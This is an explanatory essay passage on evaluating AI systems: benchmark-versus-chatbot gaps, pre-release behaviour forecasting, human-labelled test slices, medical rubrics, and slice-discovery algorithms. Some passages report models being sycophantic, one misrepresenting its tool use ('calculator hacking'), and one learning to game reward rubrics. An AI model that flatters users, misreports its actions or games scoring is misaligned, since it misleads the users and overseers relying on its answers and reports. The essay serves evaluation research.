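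The third change had gone through weeks of testing without any drop in scores. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. A suitable test therefore existed or was easy to build, but it wasn't among those Anthropic ran before the release. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get.

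In autumn 2025, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex increasingly reported that it had got worse, although the main product metrics showed no sign of this. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a dedicated team spent a week testing possible explanations and found no single large cause. A bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. More sessions were also using compaction, in which the model replaces a long conversation with a summary, and accuracy falls when this happens repeatedly. Many users may have got worse results without the model itself having declined.

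After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times in its answers asked colleagues to include the word in their check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, although none of the company's evaluation scores had fallen.

The habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI staff looked at which users were seeing it. Answers in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of the traffic. From this slice, staff traced the habit to a training reward for nerdy style, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. By then the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy setting. GPT-5.5, whose training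 had begun before OpenAI found the cause, still had the habit when the setting was off.

Mentions of goblins are mostly harmless, and counting a word is far easier than judging flattery. But investigators could also use the same steps to help find a serious fault, first turning a vague complaint into a behaviour they can count and then finding the part of the traffic where it is concentrated.

### Benchmark scores and the chatbot people use

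The Claude Code faults of 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API, which other software uses to send requests directly to a model, so tests through the API would have shown no decline. Most benchmark scores come from APIs, but most people use a chatbot, which adds hidden instructions and other software between the user and the model.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between chatbot and API scores for two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to each chatbot and to the closest matching API model, five times each. They sent the paired requests within seconds of each other, so that an update between them could not explain a difference. They asked every question in a new chat in a fresh browser,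 with memory and personalisation off. They also switched off web search and other tools, except in Gemini, where they told the model not to search.

The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the chatbot, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. The averages for each benchmark show where the gap came from:

| Benchmark | Subject | API | Chatbot |
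|---|---|---|---|
| AITA | Avoiding sycophancy | 79.1% | 67.2% |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge in many fields | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 94.4% | 93.5% |
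| ARC Challenge | School science | 99.0% | 98.6% |

Without AITA, the average gap would be about 2.4 points. AITA uses posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. Each post is paired with a version told from the other side, and a model counts as sycophantic if it tells both parties that they were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% in the chatbot. GPT-5.3 Instant was slightly less sycophantic in the chatbot than through the API, but the difference could be due to chance. A company that tested only the API could badly underestimate sycophancy, the fault that had embarrassed OpenAI a year earlier.

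The second-largest gap, on WinoGrande, is less convincing. Much of it comes from GPT-5.4 Thinking, which fell from 94% to 75%. That drop varied a lot between the five runs, so a few bad runs may account for part of it.

The systems' API rankings only partly matched their chatbot rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. A buyer can still rely on API scores to tell a strong system from a weak one.

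The chatbots were also less consistent than the API. Two attempts at the same question gave the same result, right or wrong, 94.8% of the time in the chatbots and 96.9% of the time through the API.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour by changing the API settings. Adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions made the API about as inconsistent as the chatbots, but hardly reduced the gaps in accuracy. Changing the randomness of the models' word choice made no significant difference. The companies don't disclose which model answers in a chatbot, so it may not always be the one the API provides under the same name. The cause makes little difference to a user, since the published score is too high either way. However, most users leave memory and web search on, and the study can't show whether that widens or narrows the gap.

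*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) made a similar comparison for ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and also found a difference between the two ways of using a model.

### How often evaluations mislead

The companies' accounts are good evidence that these failures happened and how. The companies admit mistakes, and the mechanisms they describe fit users' complaints. But the accounts can't show how often a bad product gets good evaluation results. A company usually publishes one only after a public complaint, so they leave out uneventful releases, unnoticed faults and bad updates that an evaluation stopped in time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year to May 2025. Outsiders have a detailed account of why the evaluations failed for one of these updates, but no comparable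 record of how well they worked for the others.

To estimate a rate, researchers need to follow every release, including the ones that went well. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues came closer to this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which checked whether evaluations of four of OpenAI's GPT-5 models before release had predicted how common 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, would be afterwards. When the frequency of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the company's usual evaluation predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would give. That evaluation uses prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, which are reasonable for stress-testing a model but not typical of what people ask.

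The researchers instead took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. Because these conversations are close to the mix the new model will receive in deployment, the frequency of a behaviour in its replies can be used directly as a forecast. This method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases. With so few cases, its true success rate could be anywhere from 67% to 99%. The range for the usual evaluation is 29% to 77%, so the new method is very likely better.

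It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that no rates would change, partly because many barely did. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but falsely presents this as a search. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

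Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private conversations can replay public ones instead. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are still accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a rare one.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about one failure in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures need other methods. A failure at that rate would still happen about 5,000 times a day in a product that handles a billion messages daily.

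## Slices defined and labelled by people

Replaying a random sample of conversations works well for finding faults that are spread across ordinary use. If a model makes dangerous mistakes only when parents ask about medicine doses, few of those mistakes will turn up in the sample, even if it gets a quarter of those questions wrong. Someone has to pick out the dose questions and check the answers separately.

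People decide which cases belong to a slice, and they judge the system's answers. The best-known early studies needed people mostly for the first task, because the right answers were already known.

### Faces, X-rays and single behaviours

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Two existing collections of faces were unsuitable because about 80% and 86% of the people in them had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. Three people labelled the portraits for sex and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The programs had these error rates:

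| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's overall error was as high as 6.3% only because the new collection was balanced. One older collection had 4.4% darker-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. With that mix and the same error rates in each group, the overall error would have been about 2.2%.

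Slicing by one attribute at a time would have shown only part of the problem. Microsoft's program was wrong about 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

Portraits from the Nordic parliaments tended to be sharper, which could have explained the gap. South Africa's portraits were of comparable quality and included people with light and dark skin. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that slice and made no other mistakes. Poor photographs are therefore an unlikely explanation, though the slice can't show the true cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the programs' training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

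Many people would think to check results by skin type and sex, but in medical images the group that matters may have no label. A category such as "lung cancer" contains several medically different kinds of case, and good results on the common kinds can hide bad results on a rare one. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

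One example is a program that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the cases it had missed and noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Every pneumothorax in the test set was then labelled as having a drain or not. The program's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The program had probably learned to recognise the tube. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, but about 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated.

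Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found performance differences of up to 20% on medically important groups. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* says these differences sometimes exceed 20%. It recommends identifying such groups in the test set from the start, which requires keeping the relevant records about each image.

The chest-drain slice came from reviewing a program's errors. Another method is to list the groups in advance, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did for hip fractures. In that case, a program found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. An advance list can include rare groups that a review of errors would miss, but it is limited by its author's knowledge, and a new treatment can make it outdated. Programs can also search automatically for groups on which a model performs poorly.

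Groups often overlap, so a low score on one slice can point to the wrong cause. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounted for this overlap in a study of breast X-rays. A program was more likely to miss an abnormality when the tissue structure was distorted, even after the researchers adjusted for age, race and breast density. Race and density had no significant link with missed cases. Someone who compared only racial groups could have overlooked the main problem.

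*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software one behaviour at a time with sentences written for the purpose. The simplest tests have an obvious answer, so a program that detects opinions should not call "the food is not bad" negative. Other tests make a change that shouldn't affect the program's answer, such as replacing one city with another, or a change with a predictable effect, such as adding a complaint to the end of a review. Templates turn each idea into hundreds of sentences. In a trial with people who build language software, those who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

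Because a CheckList test varies only one thing, a failure shows quite precisely what the program can't do. Estimating how often the failure occurs in use requires a sample of real reviews, because nobody knows how many of them resemble the test's template.

### HealthBench and its successors

Health advice rarely has a single right answer, so people also have to judge the output. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 with 5,000 conversations about health. For each one, physicians wrote down what a good reply should contain or avoid. *ClinConsensus* (2026) counts 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. A model judge decides which criteria a reply meets. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content, and

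score = points for the criteria met / maximum possible points

Suppose a father writes that his baby has a fever and is hard to wake. The rubric gives 10 points for telling him to get emergency help, and 5 points each for asking the baby's age, explaining how to take a temperature, using plain language and staying calm. A reply that does everything except tell him to get emergency help scores 20 out of 30, or 67%. A rubric score is also an average, so it can hide a fatal omission within a single answer. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark, calls this kind of scoring "compensatory" because strengths make up for failures. Its own stricter rule requires a reply to meet requirements together and reach a threshold.

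HealthBench can be sliced in several ways. It has seven themes, such as emergencies, and five axes, such as accuracy and communication. A subset called Hard contains 1,000 conversations on which models did badly. Another, Consensus, keeps 34 important criteria that several physicians had validated. OpenAI reports these scores for its models up to GPT-5:

| Model | All of HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
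|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

The same model can look very weak or nearly perfect depending on the subset. The Hard scores are low partly because of how OpenAI chose the conversations. The 4.3% missing from the Consensus score deserves more attention than the 33% missing from the overall score, because it concerns behaviour that several doctors agreed was important.

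*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) adds that the worst-case scores of leading models were a third lower, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Asking matters in practice because about half of the users in the trial by Bean and colleagues left important facts out of their first message.

In April 2026, OpenAI followed with *HealthBench Professional*, a benchmark of questions from clinicians about patient care, paperwork and medical research. At least three physicians worked on each rubric. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while the ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Without the physicians' score, a reader might take 59.0 for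 a failing grade. The comparison doesn't prove that the models are better doctors, since a rubric may reward details that an experienced physician would leave out. The scores also don't predict results in ordinary use, because about a third of the examples come from doctors who were trying to make the models fail, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

By late 2026 the original HealthBench no longer separated the best models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that screened 388 medical benchmarks, dropped it for that reason and kept HealthBench Professional. The project averages five benchmarks into an index. In November, Gemini 4 Argon led the index with 49.1 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 48.9 each. One of the five benchmarks has only 22 tasks but carries a fifth of the weight, so one task can move the index by 0.9 points,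 far more than the leader's 0.2-point margin.

The slices are more informative than the aggregate scores. On HealthBench Professional, all ten of the leading models scored higher on communicating with patients than on clinical decisions. GPT-6 Luna ranked eighth on reasoning but twentieth of 22 on carrying out tasks. The index dropped HealthBench, and its five remaining benchmarks all test work for clinicians or administrators. It therefore has no score for patients and the public, the group that OpenAI built HealthBench's everyday conversations around.

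### Reading outputs to find out what to fear

Product teams use error analysis to find out what their own systems get wrong. Someone who knows the subject reads perhaps 100 randomly chosen outputs and writes a short note on whatever is wrong with each. They then group the notes by type of failure and count the notes in each group.

Suppose a pharmacy does this with 100 of its chatbot's conversations and finds 24 faulty answers. In 11 the chatbot failed to ask for information it needed, in seven it rambled, in four it gave the wrong opening hours, and in two it suggested too high a dose for a child. The dosing errors are the least common, but if only eight of the conversations were about doses for children, the chatbot failed in a quarter of them. The pharmacy can use the counts to decide which fix would help the most users, and the failure rate for each kind of request to decide which slices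 are worth building.

OpenAI does this on a much larger scale. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how physicians read example replies and identify failures, such as missing a warning sign or ignoring how health care works where the user lives. Researchers turn this feedback into rubrics. By June 2026, physicians had reviewed over 700,000 replies. OpenAI also reports that the share of health replies flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. That figure comes from automatic monitors, and the fall could be from 10% to about 3% or from 0.1% to about 0.03%.

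### Building the slice

The pharmacy can now name the failure it fears, which is that the chatbot tells a parent to give a child too much medicine. A slice is more useful when it covers only one failure. A slice for "unsafe answers" would mix questions about doses, allergies and emergencies, so its average could hide a weakness in one of them, just as a benchmark's average can.

The next step is to write an inclusion rule, such as "The user asks how much of a non-prescription medicine to give to a child under 12, or whether an amount already given is safe." The rule should depend only on what the user wrote. If it selected conversations in which the chatbot named a dose, a new version that refused the difficult questions would remove them from the slice and lower its failure rate without giving better doses.

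Then the pharmacy needs a random sample of the cases that fit. Reading messages until it had enough would take too long for a rare kind of question, so most teams would first use a keyword search or a model to pick out candidates. Suppose a search flags 3,000 of 100,000 messages, and 1,800 of those meet the rule. The team should also read some of the unflagged messages. If two out of 500 meet the rule, the search has missed roughly 390, though with so few finds the true number could be from about 100 to 1,400. The missed cases may well be the difficult ones, such as a parent who writes "she's had two spoons already, is that ok?" and never uses the word "dose". Adding a random sample of unflagged messages, with the right weights, would cover them.

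The team draws 200 cases at random from those that meet the rule, with at most one per user. Choosing the 200 most recent cases would over-represent whatever was common that week, and choosing 200 that drew complaints would include only mistakes that someone had noticed.

The team also needs a pass or fail rule. An answer might fail if it recommends a dose above the maximum on the product's label for the child's age and weight, or if it recommends a dose when either is unknown. Refusals could pass, because they don't cause an overdose, but the team should count them separately.

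A rule that combines many requirements can be very strict. In PhysicianBench, a benchmark in *InclusionMed*, an AI agent passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint, and there are about seven per case. An agent that passed each checkpoint 95% of the time would pass about 70% of the cases if its mistakes were independent. This strictness makes sense when any single mistake would harm the patient. It makes less sense for the pharmacy, where a clumsy sentence should not count as much as an overdose.

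Two pharmacists then label all 200 answers without seeing each other's labels or knowing which version of the chatbot wrote them. Where they disagree, they discuss the case, and a third pharmacist decides if they can't settle it. The team keeps the original labels as well as the final ones. It then freezes the cases, rules and labels as version 1. If the team later changes a rule, it creates version 2 and has to relabel the old chatbot's answers before comparing them with the new chatbot's.

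### Do the two labellers agree?

Suppose the pharmacists' independent labels come out like this:

| | Second pharmacist: pass | Second pharmacist: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist: pass | 170 | 8 | 178 |
| First pharmacist: fail | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 182 of the 200 answers, or 91%, which sounds excellent. But both pass about nine answers in ten, so they would agree on most of them even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

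κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that both would say "pass" plus the probability that both would say "fail", if each kept to their own overall rates:

(178/200 × 180/200) + (22/200 × 20/200) = 0.801 + 0.011 = 0.812

κ = (0.91 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) = 0.52

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the pharmacists' agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect. As the table shows, only 12 of the 30 answers that at least one pharmacist failed were failed by both, which is why kappa is not higher.

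Kappa also has a weakness, which is that it can be low when one label is much more common than the other, even if the labellers usually agree. If half the answers had been bad and the pharmacists had still agreed on 91%, kappa would have been 0.82 instead of 0.52. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents summarise medical research, had this problem because the agents satisfied most criteria most of the time. It therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the pharmacists, AC1 is 0.89. People could quote whichever figure supports their view of how reliable the labels are, and publishing the four numbers in the table avoids that dispute.

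A third measure, F1, is calculated separately for each label. For "fail", it is twice the number of answers that both labelled "fail", divided by the total number of "fail" labels, which gives 24 / 42, or 0.57. For "pass", it is 0.95. Their average, macro-F1, is 0.76.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used macro-F1 to compare HealthBench's model judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians on 3,000 examples. The macro-F1 was 0.707 between the judge and physicians and 0.681 between physicians, so the judge can stand in for a physician about as well as another physician could. That is useful for scoring thousands of replies, but neither figure is high. A judge can also match physicians on average and still do worse on one kind of criterion, so a team that cares about doses should check how well the judge agrees with physicians on criteria about doses.

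The chatbot's measured failure rate depends on how the pharmacists' disagreements are handled. Their individual rates were similar, at 11% and 10%, but they did not always fail the same answers. If an answer fails only when both pharmacists fail it, the rate is 6%. If one vote is enough, it is 15%. OpenAI used the second, more cautious rule when it screened SWE-bench tasks. That rule is probably also better for overdoses if there is no time for discussion.

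### Criteria that change during grading

The procedure assumes that the team already knows what counts as a failure. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often don't know this in advance. The researchers built a tool, EvalGen, that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs and writes automatic checks for each criterion. Users grade some outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match their grades. Nine professionals who work with language models tried it on a task that involved extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

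The participants needed criteria to grade outputs but discovered those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

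Participants could even interpret the same rule differently. They wanted no hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which tested for the symbol, and its results matched only the second participant's grades.

A study of nine people working with someone else's tweets can't show how common criteria drift is, and a pharmacist who labels doses against a printed maximum will probably change criteria less. But the mechanism is plausible, and it can bias a comparison. If a labeller grades the old chatbot's answers first and relaxes the rule halfway through, the new chatbot will look better than it is. Shuffling the two sets of answers together prevents this.

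A trial round deals with most of the remaining drift. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. Both pharmacists could label 30 answers, compare notes and rewrite the rule before starting afresh with the 200. As they compare notes, they should ask why they are changing each rule. Learning that a parent's "spoon" might mean a teaspoon or a tablespoon is a good reason, but accepting "most" instead of "all" because the model keeps failing may only lower the standard to what the model can do.

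Drift will also return with each new model, since a new model can fail in ways the rule wasn't written to cover. One participant asked whether keeping an evaluation up to date meant repeating the whole process, and more or less all of it does have to be repeated for the affected rule.

### Failures that nobody suspected

The most serious limitation of slices defined by people is that they miss weaknesses outside the categories people chose. A slice for children's doses, for example, won't reveal that the chatbot gives bad advice to people with kidney disease. Slices based on existing records have the same limitation. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that sorting X-rays by recorded attributes can't expose a weakness that depends on image properties that no one recorded.

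The best protection is to label a random sample of all cases alongside the targeted slices. With 300 labels, the pharmacy might use 200 for children's doses and 100 for conversations chosen at random. The random sample has a 63% chance of including at least one example of a failure that affects 1% of conversations, but only a 10% chance for one that affects 0.1%. Users' complaints can reveal some of the failures that the sample misses, as they did with Claude Code, but only those that users are able to notice, and a parent who gets a wrong dose may never find out.

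The random sample also gives an overall failure rate, which a set of hand-picked slices can't.

### Disagreement with good reasons

Labellers sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake or the rule was badly written, but experts can also disagree after carefully reading a clear rule. For example, a doctor in a city may tell a parent to have a fever checked the same day, while a colleague whose patients live five hours from a clinic may reasonably advise waiting. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites a test of emergency medicine in which physicians gave exactly the same score for the final diagnosis only 52.6% of the time. It also cites MedHELM, a medical benchmark on which clinicians' ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

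Forcing a single label onto cases where labellers disagree hides the disagreement. HealthBench's Consensus subset avoids the problem by keeping only criteria that several physicians had validated, which makes its scores easier to defend but leaves out the contested cases. Evaluators can instead keep every case, report how many had split labels, and calculate the result under each way of settling them. If chatbot A fails less often than chatbot B whichever pharmacist's labels are used, the disagreement doesn't matter for choosing between them. If the order depends on the pharmacist, the slice doesn't show which chatbot is better.

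Labelling some pharmacists' own answers under the same rule also helps, because it gives a human baseline like the one in METR's review.

### Slices as training targets

Once a slice is public, developers can train on it. Training with rubrics has become a standard technique. *ConRub-Med* (2026) describes training a model with medical rubrics as the reward, then testing it on benchmarks including HealthBench Hard. OpenAI uses physicians' feedback both to measure its models and to improve them.

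Training a model on a rubric can do some good, for example if the rubric gives points for sending a father to the emergency room and the model learns to do so. But the model may instead learn to add "seek emergency care" to every reply because it earns points, without learning when the advice matters. Testing on a private slice built under the same rules can distinguish these outcomes. If a model improves by 20 points on the public cases and by 5 on fresh private ones, most of the gain is specific to the published cases.

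Keeping a slice private works only if the underlying material is new to the model. *InclusionMed* has a private benchmark of 312 diagnostic cases adapted from case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and models may well have been trained on the original reports, including the diagnoses. *EvidenceAgentBench* takes its reference conclusions from reviews published since July 2026, after the published training cut-offs of the major commercial models. This material stays new only until the next models come out, so someone has to keep replacing the items.

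Replacing test cases makes progress harder to follow, because a score may change when the cases do. A team could replace a quarter of its cases every few months and compare models on the remaining three quarters. It could also run the old model on the new cases, which requires some labelling but shows whether they are harder than the old ones.

### Publishing results item by item

Outsiders could find many of the slices that a benchmark's builders never thought of, if they could see how each model did on each item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should routinely publish these results. Their collection, OpenEval, holds more than 8 million responses and scores on over 225,000 items from 64 benchmark datasets. If such data included enough questions about children's doses, a hospital could pick them out and compare models on them without running the models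 itself.

Jiang and colleagues also found a fault in part of the bAbI benchmark that no average would have revealed. This part tests simple deduction with questions such as what Emily the wolf is afraid of, given that wolves are afraid of mice. When they grouped the items by which models got them right, items with the same correct answer mostly fell into the same group. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Some of the differences between models therefore seem to reflect which animal each model tends to name rather than how well it reasons.

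The researchers also found that obvious labels, such as subject, may be the wrong ones to slice by. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the main differences between models seemed to depend more on the kind of thinking a question needed, such as multi-step calculation or simple recall, than on its subject. A model's "physics" score can therefore mix abilities that vary separately. This evidence is more tentative, because GPT-5 proposed the names for the kinds of thinking, which the researchers then revised.

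Publishing items makes it easier to train on them, so some researchers prefer to encrypt test data or keep it behind closed interfaces. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favours companies that already have the data, and that open results help others detect leaks. Detecting a leak is useful but doesn't restore the test. For slices about dangerous mistakes, a better compromise is to publish each item's score, its slice labels and both labellers' verdicts while the item is in use, and its text when it is retired. Until then, outsiders can regroup the results only by the labels they are given. A hospital that wanted results on kidney disease would have to wait for the text or ask the people who hold it to add that label.

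## Automatic search for weak slices

A hospital can ask for a model's results on kidney disease only if somebody there already suspects that the model does badly on it. Slice discovery methods try to remove that requirement by automatically searching the model's right and wrong answers on a test set for groups of similar cases on which it does badly.

### The slice discovery problem

In the definition that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give, a model is weak on a slice if

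expected performance inside the slice < expected performance outside it − ε

The margin ε depends on the application. In their experiments it was 10 percentage points of accuracy. The program gets the model and a set of cases with known right answers, but is not told which slices exist. It has to return groups of cases that match the weak slices.

A slice must also be coherent, meaning that someone who knows the field could say what its members have in common. Without this condition the problem would be trivial, because a method could return the set of all wrong answers, which has an error rate of 100%. The chest X-rays without a drain are a coherent weak slice, which a discovery method would have to find from the images alone.

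### How Domino works

Domino first turns each case into a vector (a list of numbers), so that similar cases get similar vectors. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, which gives a picture and its description similar vectors.

It then sorts the cases into groups by vector, true label and the model's prediction together. For each case and each possible group it calculates

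P(group) × P(vector | group) × [P(label | group) × P(prediction | group)]^γ

and adds these up over the groups. The program adjusts the groups until the whole set of cases is as probable as possible. With a high γ, members of a group tend to share the same kind of error, such as cats that the model took for dogs. With a low γ, they mainly look alike.

The last step describes each group in words. Domino averages the vectors in the group, subtracts the average vector for the group's most common class, and picks the closest match from a list of thousands of phrases. For a group of cats photographed at night, subtracting the average vector for cats should leave a vector close to the one for "night".

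Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a slice on which they knew the model was weak. Some of the slices were rare in the training data, and some had many wrong labels. Others broke a pattern that the model had learned to rely on, as the missing chest drains did. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed nearly two thirds of them, a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a model has no weak slices.

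Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure coherence directly. Their program links each case to its nearest neighbours and counts a group as compact if its members have many links to one another. It gives each case a weight w between 0 and 1, and chooses the weights that maximise

Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ ΣΣ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

Here lᵢ is the size of the model's error on case i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if case j is one of the nearest neighbours of case i and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets how much compactness counts, and a limit on the sum of the weights keeps the group small. On the public part of Domino's benchmark, 47% to 61% of the top ten cases in a group belonged to the known weak slice, depending on the type of slice. For Domino, the range was 36% to 53%.

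Because the method needs only the size of each error, it works for tasks other than classification. In street scenes, it showed that a detector performed poorly on pedestrians at night. On chest X-rays of ill patients, it returned a group on which the classifier was right 31.5% of the time, compared with 45.5% for all ill patients. The sampled images in that group were all frontal views. The 31.5% applies only to images that the program picked partly because the classifier had got them wrong, so it does not show that the classifier is bad at frontal views.

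### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people who look at such groups form correct beliefs about a model. The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning, and the model detected objects in everyday photographs. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), the researchers took four groups from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, another clustering method. They added four random selections of the model's errors as a baseline.

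Each participant saw 12 of the 60 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. Each group appeared as 20 photographs with the errors marked. The participant described in words where the model seemed to fail, selected the photographs that fitted the description, and rated how hard the description was to write.

The researchers then checked each description by looking for up to 40 photographs that matched it, whether or not the model had got them right. They called the description correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on typical photographs of the same object. They could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions because they found too few matching photographs for the rest.

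| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Photographs that fitted, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped participants. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could be due to chance, and about half of the beliefs participants formed from its groups were wrong. Yet PlaneSpot's groups looked as coherent as Domino's, and participants found both easier to describe than the random errors.

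For the two algorithms together, how many of the 20 photographs fitted a description had almost no correlation with whether it was correct (0.06). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions. This is a strong reason not to treat coherence as a sign that a method works, as earlier researchers often did.

A coherent group can mislead because the algorithm, which searches for errors, may pick an unrepresentative part of a larger group. Suppose a model misses 30% of all giraffes and 30% of giraffes behind fences. In 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences, it misses 60. The algorithm could easily pick 20 of these photographs that include 16 of the misses. Anyone who saw only those 20 would blame the fence, although the model misses giraffes behind fences no more often than other giraffes.

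Participants also disagreed about what they saw. Three people described each group, and all three gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. A team that shows a group to one engineer may therefore get a different diagnosis than a colleague would have given.

The study is small, and its participants were students with no special knowledge of the photographs. The researchers drew the matching photographs from the same collection that the algorithms had searched, so participants may have already seen some of them. That would make the descriptions look more accurate than they were. The result dates from 2023 and concerns an image model much simpler than today's systems.

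### Later tests with people

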